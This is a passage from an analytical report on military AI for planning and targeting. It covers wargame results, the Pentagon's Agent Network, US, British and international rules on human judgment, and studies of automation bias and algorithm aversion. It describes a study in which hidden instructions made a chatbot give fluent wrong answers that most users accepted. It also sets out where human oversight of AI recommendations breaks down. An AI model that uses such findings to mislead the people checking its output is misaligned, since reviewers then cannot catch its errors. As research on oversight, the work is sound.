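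Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, and people forgot some of it under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. The experiment used unclassified substitutes for the systems and data that the officers knew. War on the Rocks notes that the trial lasted two weeks, too short to show how a tool would perform as its data and surroundings changed. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers introduced events such as airfield closures by hand.

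The comparison is between the best tool and typical human performance. Henley gives no validity figure for the other tools, and the best human team may have done much better than 48 per cent. "Viable" means only that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, so a plan to bomb a bridge could be viable even if the commander needed the bridge the next day.

The published results also don't show how well officers planned when they used the tools, the measure that matters most for a future staff. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person often lowers performance when the machine alone outperforms the person alone, so a headquarters can't assume that officers would improve on the best tool's plans. Ohlund said that none of the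 companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in developing an executable plan.

### Wargames with less prepared problems

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Army War College, a Pacific wargame on 18 July 2025 in which one team could use Donovan, software running the language model GPT-4o. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players discovered only after 30 minutes of play. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

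In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training developed a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Taiwan wasn't mentioned in the scenario, the students' papers or the software's output. This suggests that people and software working from the same incomplete brief may overlook the same things. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude more broadly that language models can't reason about situations without precedent, but the students missed Taiwan too, and one omission by one model can't establish a limit on all language models.

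Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. A newer model might well have noticed the resource limits, but it would be less likely to stop a tired team from settling on the first convincing plan, and a more persuasive model might make this worse. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that officers think about a problem before consulting AI and see models fail in training before using them in operations. They argue that current agents don't justify a major reorganisation of staffs.

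The War College and Nellis results are compatible, because the best tool in DASH 3 had carefully prepared data and a defined standard of success, while the wargame teams had to decide for themselves what mattered. Headquarters do both kinds of work, so a high score on prepared problems supports automating parts of planning but is a poor guide to how many planners a headquarters needs.

### Agent Network

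The Pentagon is already giving AI agents to existing commands. On 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, it unveiled Agent Network, one of seven priority projects in its AI strategy. The network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The contractors include Lumbra and Palantir, whose technology underlies the Maven system.

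The Pentagon, now called the Department of War (DOW), says in its press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. These statements describe formal authority. In SYNTHComm's terms, the network works at about level 2, where the main danger is that software narrows the options before anyone deliberates.

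Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports doubts about what agents can do. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model performs only a limited number of operations for each *token*, a small unit of text, so it can't reliably complete tasks that need more computation. Agents can avoid part of this limit by passing calculations to ordinary software, but someone has to check that they chose the right program and gave it the right data.

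Supervising the agents may be harder than building them. A defence intelligence security official, who doesn't work directly on Agent Network, told Defense One that the department's staff can build their own agents, but that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge and governing all of them would be nearly impossible. SYNTHComm's decision logs would be of little use if a headquarters had hundreds of agents and nobody had time to read the logs.

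### Harder to destroy or easier to break?

Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that speed can partly make up for a smaller force, and that a small staff is faster and harder to target. It needs less equipment, gives off fewer radio signals, and can move or spread out more easily. Balis and O'Neill also expect smaller headquarters with fewer layers. They report that a British brigade used automation to do parts of its planning ten times faster, a figure that comes from an interview with the army's chief data officer.

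But they doubt that armies will cut headquarters as far as the technology permits. Extra people make up for human mistakes now and would be needed to make up for AI mistakes. The enemy will also try to destroy the headquarters or cut its links, and software that plans around the clock may create more work for staff, who still need to sleep.

In an example with assumed numbers, a headquarters has 60 officers in one place, and the enemy has a 50 per cent chance of destroying it. AI allows the commander to replace it with 24 officers spread across four small posts, each with a 20 per cent chance of destruction. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all four posts is 0.2⁴, or less than 0.2 per cent, so the staff is much harder to destroy completely.

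Suppose that only one post has officers who understand intelligence, only one has logisticians, and so on. The staff then loses an essential function if the enemy destroys any of the four posts. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, which is higher than the risk to the original headquarters. Giving each function a second post reduces the chance to about 15 per cent but requires 48 officers, which removes most of the saving in officers. If all the posts depend on one network, jamming it could stop them all at once.

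AI could make some of this duplication easier, because every post can run a copy of the same agents. An intelligence officer could then take over logistics if the logisticians were lost. But she would need to know enough about logistics to notice a bad estimate, so the small staff would need officers with broader training than most have today.

War on the Rocks proposes a compromise in which headquarters cut the work that produces information, such as collecting data and assembling briefings, but keep most of the people who coordinate it, challenge it and answer for decisions. This would protect against two dangers of a smaller headquarters: officers trusting polished plans they didn't build, and officers forgetting how to plan without machines. An enemy could exploit that trust with decoys and false signals, without breaking into the software.

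The compromise has its own drawback, because many officers learn to challenge estimates by first producing a few hundred themselves. If a headquarters removes the junior posts, it can rely on its experienced planners for some years but will have trouble replacing them. Balis and O'Neill therefore want smaller headquarters to keep roles in which future commanders can learn, which means employing some people whose immediate work a machine could do.

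War on the Rocks also suggests that the Pentagon use one headquarters to test alternative designs. The test would need harsher conditions than those at Nellis. The U.S. Army reports that in May 2026 its 4th Infantry Division tested a new command system against cyber and electromagnetic attacks modelled on real threats. The headquarters test could put a large staff and a small one through the same attacks, send false reports to both, and remove a key officer from each without warning.

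## What do official rules require of the human?

SYNTHComm leaves each headquarters to decide when its AI agents must wait for a person. The oldest official rules come from the law of war and apply whatever tools an officer uses. They require people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. An officer can't meet that duty by pointing to a program's output. But the law doesn't specify how long she must look, what she must see or how many recommendations she may approve in an hour. Rules written for AI mostly leave out these details too.

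### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both versions for leaving the phrase ambiguous. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the Pentagon had kept the wording, which was central to the American position in UN talks.

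The wording is vague because a single precise standard would be too strict for some decisions or too loose for others. A ship's crew facing 20 incoming missiles can't approve every shot, whereas an officer considering a strike on a house may have an hour to study it. But vague wording also means that a manufacturer, a commander and an inspector can each decide that a different amount of human judgment is appropriate.

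The phrase also concerns design, so a weapon can satisfy it if an operator is able to exercise judgment, even if she never does. Other clauses partly make up for this. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment, and the weapon's display must show its status clearly and give procedures for switching functions off. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.

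The directive's strictest requirement is that three senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it (a human on the loop). Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected (a human in the loop), do not need this approval. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, such as supervised defences against missile attacks on a ship.

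In the howitzer example, software that fires unless an officer objects would need the senior review, but software that waits for her approval would not, even if it found and identified the howitzer by itself and gave her ten seconds to decide. One selection can also cover a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

### Software that isn't a weapon

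The directive applies only to weapon systems. A program that recommends targets to a commander doesn't launch weapons, and neither does one that drafts an assessment of which buildings belong to a naval base. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is part of the weapon it serves, but this argument is weaker for a program that serves a whole headquarters, and it barely applies to one that drafts intelligence assessments. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes abroad.

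The military's targeting doctrine does cover recommendations. Bloomberg News, which reviewed the unpublished text, reports in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that the Pentagon revised it in April 2026. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes. It also envisages a move from humans in the loop to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply any.

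Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206, which set standards for finished intelligence, don't specify what the reviewer of an AI-generated draft should check first or whether she should form her own view before reading it.

The Pentagon has set more precise rules for AI-written code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified input and test it about as rigorously as code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. Classified procedures may give officers equally detailed instructions for checking a recommended target, but the public rules do not.

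### International and British rules

The United States proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, but isn't legally binding. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes its clause on training, under which states should ensure that people who use military AI, or approve its use, understand it well enough to make judgments suited to the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

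The clause covers people who approve the use of AI, so it applies to senior officers as well as operators. It sets no length for the training and doesn't require trainees to pass a test. It also doesn't address the risk that people will neglect AI, although Kahn and colleagues argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. Officers who understood a system's capabilities as well as its limits might avoid both.

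The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have produced only a draft, and their mandate runs to the end of 2026. The May 2025 version would have states take measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible, but it covers only weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. It wouldn't cover an officer who approves a program's recommendations, although she is at least as exposed to automation bias.

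In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is the clearest international commitment but also the narrowest. If early-warning software wrongly reported an attack, a president could have full control of the decision and still base it on a false premise. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, would have covered such software because it called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The United States dropped that clause from the final version.

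Britain's rules are broader than the American directive. Its 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as vague as the American one. JSP 936, a 2024 defence ministry directive, applies to AI throughout the ministry's work, including software that plans or summarises. It makes designated senior officers responsible for ensuring that their organisations use AI responsibly, but they and their project teams still have to work out how much checking each tool needs.

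| Rule | Force | Does it cover software that recommends targets? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Only as part of a weapon | Designs that allow "appropriate" judgment |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes | Training for users and approvers |
| UN draft | None unless states adopt it | Only as part of an autonomous weapon | Measures against automation bias |
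| US-China statement | Political commitment | No | Human control of the nuclear decision |
| JSP 936 | British ministry policy | Yes | Senior officers responsible for AI |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time, a maximum number of approvals per shift or an error rate at which people must stop using a tool. They therefore don't prevent the situation in which ten reviewers face 5,000 outputs a day.

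### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI Acceleration Strategy that calls for an "AI-first" military. It directs officials to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and to remove bureaucratic barriers to their use. It also argues that moving too slowly is riskier than deploying imperfectly aligned AI.

The strategy leaves the requirements for human judgment in place but makes them harder to meet. A month is little time to find out where a new model goes wrong, and even less to find out whether officers notice its mistakes.

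President Trump gave the policy more weight on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year. Military Times still cited the 2023 version as the Pentagon's rule in its report on a congressional hearing that month. The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it as needed. A human on the loop could satisfy that definition, and so might someone who steps in only after the first mistaken strike.

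The memorandum also rescinded its 2024 predecessor and the accompanying guidance, which had covered some of the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. That guidance barred agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers, and from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises the new memorandum for giving only lip service to rights. The memorandum does order a replacement governance policy and a classified annex, so there could be stricter rules that the public can't read.

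Contracts might have set some of the missing limits. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. Limits on use will therefore have to come mainly from the government's own rules and from Congress.

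### Who checks that anyone follows the rules?

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Its October 2026 report, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), compared the projects with a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the memo, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

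Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the staffing figure doesn't depend on the sample. Three people can't give much advice to more than 300 projects, even if every project manager wants their help.

The Pentagon has also weakened its means of learning from mistakes. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, including a centre for analysis and training. Federal law now requires it to operate the centre, but that evidently didn't protect the rest of the programme. According to Military Times, a review released by the Pentagon's inspector general in May 2026 found that the programme had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for its data platform had ended and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. A service would need these people and records to estimate how many of a machine's errors its reviewers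 catch.

Congress has mostly required disclosure. The Pentagon must notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 and report on the autonomous weapons it approves and fields. It must also report on civilian casualties each year, but the law doesn't require it to disclose whether AI contributed to an incident. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that requirement. Congress has gone further on nuclear weapons, declaring a US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

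### Does requiring a human make bad tools look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that more staff and clearer wording wouldn't be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, mostly for civilian uses such as courts, policing and welfare. They commonly let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it.

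Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. In the research he reviews, people rely on a tool's advice too much or too little, and requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. He argues that oversight therefore only seems to solve the problem, but it lets agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to reject. When a tool fails, its makers and the officials who bought it can blame the overseer.

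The Pentagon's public statements fit the second claim fairly well. When Bloomberg News asked about the new targeting doctrine, an official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This answer identifies who approves a strike but is no evidence that the approver can recognise a bad one. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made the same objection at the September hearing: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

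Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Courts can try an officer but not a program, and investigators can ask her why she acted. An officer who expects those questions has a reason to demand better evidence, and she can refuse an order she believes is unlawful. People also notice things that nobody thought to put in a rule. The hearing opened with the case of Nick Ellison, an army squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004, who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

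Ellison was looking at the man himself. An officer who sees only a box on a screen with a percentage beside it is far less likely to notice something unexpected, so Ellison's case supports keeping people in such decisions only if they can see what matters.

Green's claim about ability is too sweeping for targeting. His evidence comes largely from civilian tasks, and wrong strikes do so much harm that even a reviewer who misses many errors can be worth having. His claim about legitimacy is harder to answer, because it holds whenever an agency relies on a reviewer without measuring which errors she catches.

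Legal responsibility depends on what a person knew and could have checked. Suppose an officer has 30 seconds to approve a target and can't see that its database entry is ten years old. A court might well find that she did everything feasible. The less time and information a headquarters gives its approvers, the harder it is to hold them responsible for a mistake, which defeats the purpose of naming an approver. Responsibility would then have to extend to whoever set the pace and approved the tool for use.

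Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then submit their case for public approval. Directive 3000.09 already requires something similar to the first step. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that its displays, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. The Pentagon could extend this requirement to software that recommends targets, and test officers on recommendations with known errors. Public approval would be difficult for classified systems, but congressional committees could examine the results in closed session.

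## Do officers and analysts rely on machines too much or too little?

A few researchers have tested how often people follow advice that is sometimes wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with a military task, though not with soldiers. They asked 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

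### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

Respondents learned which features of the wings and tail to look for, then practised on five pictures, with feedback after each. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds, and part or all of a feature was hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, and could then keep or change their answer.

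The teammate was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Some respondents read that it had undergone "extensive testing and training", while others read that it was still being tested and trained. Its recommendation was randomly right or wrong. In a ninth condition, respondents received no advice, so their first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. They gave each respondent a score from 0 to 1 for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The predicted chance that a respondent would change an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the lowest score, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the highest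 score.

The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. The 16 per cent figure seems to be for a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. The published coefficients give a rate of about 19 per cent at 0.86, the highest score anyone achieved. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about how experts behave.

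Changing an answer on an algorithm's advice isn't the same as automation bias, since the advice was right half the time. More direct evidence comes from respondents who had done badly when practising. Among those with little AI background, about half of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice were for the better, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with more background. Knowing about AI may therefore have helped people tell which advice to take.

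Most respondents were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the planes apart does no worse by following a teammate's advice. People who got every practice picture wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Respondents deferred most to the well-tested human and chose the AI over the human only when both were still in training, so they did not simply prefer machines.

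### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
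|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice ("automation bias") | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change to a right answer on AI advice ("algorithm aversion") | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The difference in the second row is statistically significant, but the one in the third is not. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to follow wrong advice but just as reluctant to follow right advice.

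These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, since the totals of 1,592 and 516 are about what one would expect for all those rounds. About half the advice was right, so a person who followed every wrong recommendation would score only about 50 per cent for automation bias. The chance that a person given wrong advice would follow it was therefore roughly double the published figures.

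A regression in the same paper supports this reading. It covers 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, and controls for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. The estimated error rates are 18.2 per cent for the public (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 per cent for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1). The cadets did better on both measures, though their figure is based on only 20 errors.

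Doubling the aversion figures gives a stranger result, because it implies that both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. This is probably because the count includes rounds in which the first answer already agreed with the advice, so there was nothing to change. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score zero for automation bias and about 50 per cent for algorithm aversion, which is close to both groups' aversion scores.

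A fairer measure would count only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The paper doesn't give that number, but its practice scores allow a rough estimate. The cadets correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft. If they did as well in the test, their first answer was wrong in about 59 of the roughly 258 rounds with right advice, and they corrected about 29 of those, or half. The public correctly identified 52 per cent in practice, and the same calculation gives 78 corrections out of 382 wrong first answers, or a fifth.

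These estimates are crude, because the test rounds were harder than the practice rounds and a small change in the counts would shift the estimates a lot. But they suggest that the cadets may have been more willing than the public to accept a correction. The finding that the two groups were equally averse should carry little weight until someone publishes the counts broken down by first answer.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets changed their answers more often when they read that the teammate was well tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). The young members of the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The paper's summary statistics put switching in both groups at about twice these levels, so the contrast is more informative than the exact figures. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible in a headquarters,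 but it couldn't help anyone in this experiment because the advice was wrong half the time, however the researchers described its source.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped cadets to be appropriately skeptical of AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove it, because they didn't test the cadets before the training or compare them with cadets who hadn't received it. Defense One (2026) was less careful, and took from the study the "reassuring news" that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI.

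The two groups differed in many other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into common use. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technology and that the average person is still a beginner with AI. The pictures in the task don't depend on technology, but three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could have changed how people treat a machine's advice. The cadets were also mostly men, all came from one selective American academy, and received a little course credit. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

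The most obvious alternative explanation is the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft. Someone who can see that the wing is the wrong shape has a reason to reject bad advice, whatever they think of AI. The cadets' advantage remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment can't remove all of skill's effect. The same regression showed no detectable effect of AI background, which casts some doubt on the view that the cadets did better because they had learned about AI.

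The cadets' answers to a separate set of questions do fit that view. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. Cadets were more likely than the public to think AI dangerous, but also more likely to find it exciting and see benefits in it. An army would want its training to produce roughly this attitude, although people who already held it may also be more likely to apply to West Point.

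The experiment also leaves out some ways officers might rely on machines too much. It counted only errors of commission. Respondents never had to notice an aircraft that the software had missed, so the cadets' rate of omission errors is unknown. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and respondents didn't learn during it whether the teammate had been right, so they had no track record that could make them complacent. An officer who has seen a program succeed for six months may stop checking it. In the Rovira experiment, wrong recommendations did more harm when the software was usually right, and a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found the same pattern more widely.

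An academy could settle the question about training by giving the course to a randomly chosen half of a class and testing everyone before the other half takes it.

### Serving officers

Cadets have not yet had to decide whether a unit should use a system. Paul Lushenko, now at the US Army War College, has surveyed people closer to that decision. He warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers can approve technologies they don't trust. In *Trust but verify* (2024), he reported that service members on the whole questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war between the United States and a rival of similar strength.

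He ran survey experiments to find out what their trust depends on. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* explains that he varied nine attributes of the technologies he described, including how the military would use them, for what purpose and with what oversight. If respondents trust a drone more when the description mentions a human supervisor, and the descriptions otherwise vary at random, the supervisor is probably the reason. Trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective respondents expected it to be, and how it was regulated.

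Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used the same approach to study AI that advises on strategy. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. Kahn and colleagues summarise his research as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it.

Officers may not act on the trust they state in a survey. But the finding that officers approve systems they distrust shows how the same decision could lead to either neglect or overreliance. For example, a colonel might approve a planning tool because headquarters wants it. Her staff might share her doubts and not use it, or they might take her signature as evidence that somebody had checked it and rely on it too much.

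The best evidence that military personnel rely too little on machines comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. The study found strong algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that many people fear. Its sample was more than eight times the size of the West Point sample, and its task was much closer to the decisions at issue.

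Even so, rejecting a machine's recommendation counts as neglect only if the recommendation was right. A soldier may accept that the software has found the enemy and still refuse to strike because too many civilians would die. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, she would be accepting the prediction and exercising judgment. An army that treated every such refusal as aversion, and trained its soldiers not to refuse, could end up carrying out more unlawful strikes.

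### "Cognitive surrender"

In these experiments the advice was a single word or a proposed target. Analysts increasingly use chatbots, which give reasons with their answers and can be consulted before the analyst has thought about the problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the use of chatbots in this way in three experiments at the Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in total.

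Participants worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten feels right. A chatbot running GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

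In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
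| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The table shows the harm better than the 79.8 per cent figure does. More than half of the answers were wrong even without a chatbot, so many of the people who followed its wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the chatbot was right half the time, people with access to it answered about 51 per cent of the puzzles correctly, slightly more than people without it.

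Shaw and Nave also could not see whether participants had thought about the answer. They counted anyone who consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer as having surrendered. Some participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Others may have reasoned that ChatGPT usually gets such puzzles right, which was a fair assumption because they did not know the researchers had told the model to make mistakes.

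The chatbot also made people more confident, which is harder to excuse. People with it rated their own confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, against 65.3 per cent for people without it, and those who received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident. A supervisor who asked an analyst how confident she was would learn little about whether the chatbot had misled her.

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle. Among those who opened the chatbot, the time limit hardly changed how often they copied its wrong answers (72.3 per cent, against 74.6 per cent without a limit). It did more damage to their own reasoning. Across the three experiments, people normally replaced about a fifth of the chatbot's wrong answers with right ones. Under time pressure they did so only 6.2 per cent of the time, because many who rejected its answer then gave another wrong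 one. An officer in a hurry may therefore rightly distrust a recommendation but be unable to improve on it.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and a chance in a $20 lottery, and were told after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, which suggests better calibrated reliance rather than a general rise in suspicion. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, and the design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Intelligence analysts seldom get feedback so quickly.

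Results from seven puzzles show that people will accept a fluent wrong answer that they could have checked with a minute's arithmetic. They can't establish the broader claim in Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary for managers that AI is a third system of thought, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation.

The results look very different from those at West Point, partly because the researchers counted different things. When people at Wharton consulted the chatbot on a puzzle it got wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. They consulted it on 52.8 per cent of those puzzles, so they adopted its error on about 42 per cent of them. The comparable figures for the aircraft task are 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

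Part of the remaining gap may arise because the aircraft task made everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the Wharton participants could ask the chatbot first. But the puzzles were also designed to mislead, and the chatbot gave reasons for its answers, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much the order matters.

### Tools that people don't open

In most of these experiments, participants received advice whether they wanted it or not, but an analyst at work can choose not to open the program. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) distinguish between whether an organisation acquires a tool, whether its staff choose to consult it regularly, and whether they take its advice when they do. An agency can buy an excellent program and train people to weigh its output correctly, but still gain little because they seldom use it.

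Their study draws on 16 interviews with people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, some of them practitioners and others researchers who work closely with practitioners. It identifies four influences on whether people use a tool:

- **Background.** Professionals give weight to experience that a model lacks. One interviewee believed in writing everything himself or herself, perhaps because of how he or she was taught.
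- **Views of the tool.** Interviewees worried about invented facts and about mistakes that nobody could explain.
- **Consequences for the user.** People consider their legal and professional liability and whether the tool will add to their workload.
- **Effects on others.** They also think about their organisation and the people their decisions affect.

A participant from the legal field said that a defence lawyer could once cross-examine a probation officer who thought her client would reoffend, but can't question the score that replaces the officer. An intelligence analyst has a similar problem if her supervisor asks why she believes an attack is likely and she has only a program's estimate. Several interviewees preferred chatbots to tools that deliver a single recommendation, because they could ask a chatbot follow-up questions. The Wharton results suggest some caution, since a tool that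 gives explanations can also persuade people when it is wrong.

Sixteen people are too few to show how common each reason is, and only two of them worked in law. Yu and Talwalkar looked for people with experience of AI, so they were unlikely to interview anyone who had refused to use it. None of the four fields was national security. The interviews are mainly useful as a list of possible causes that an agency could investigate when its staff avoid a tool.

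*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2025), a law review article, adds motives for rejecting even a reliable tool. People want to make their own decisions, they may feel moral or emotional distaste for a machine's judgment, and they believe that certain experts know things an algorithm can't. The last belief is sometimes true, since an analyst who has met a foreign general may know something about him that isn't in any database.

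These causes call for different responses. If staff think a program is inaccurate, testing it on their own work can show whether they are right. A test won't help if they are worried about blame. Suppose an officer makes 20 errors in 100 decisions by herself and would make 15 with software, and her superiors forgive half of the errors she makes on her own but none that she makes by following a machine. She would be blamed for 10 errors without the software and 15 with it. It therefore makes sense for her not to use the software, even though the army would be better off with fewer errors. Making the software somewhat more accurate wouldn't change her mind.

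Participants in all four fields also described attitudes growing more positive as people gained experience with the tools, particularly where the organisation supported them. One described clinicians trying out a secure language model that their institution had introduced hospital-wide. In law, by contrast, an interviewee said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT at all. Shame may reduce use, but it may also lead people to hide it, and a supervisor won't know to check a draft for machine errors if she believes a person wrote it.

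### Staff work at the Pentagon

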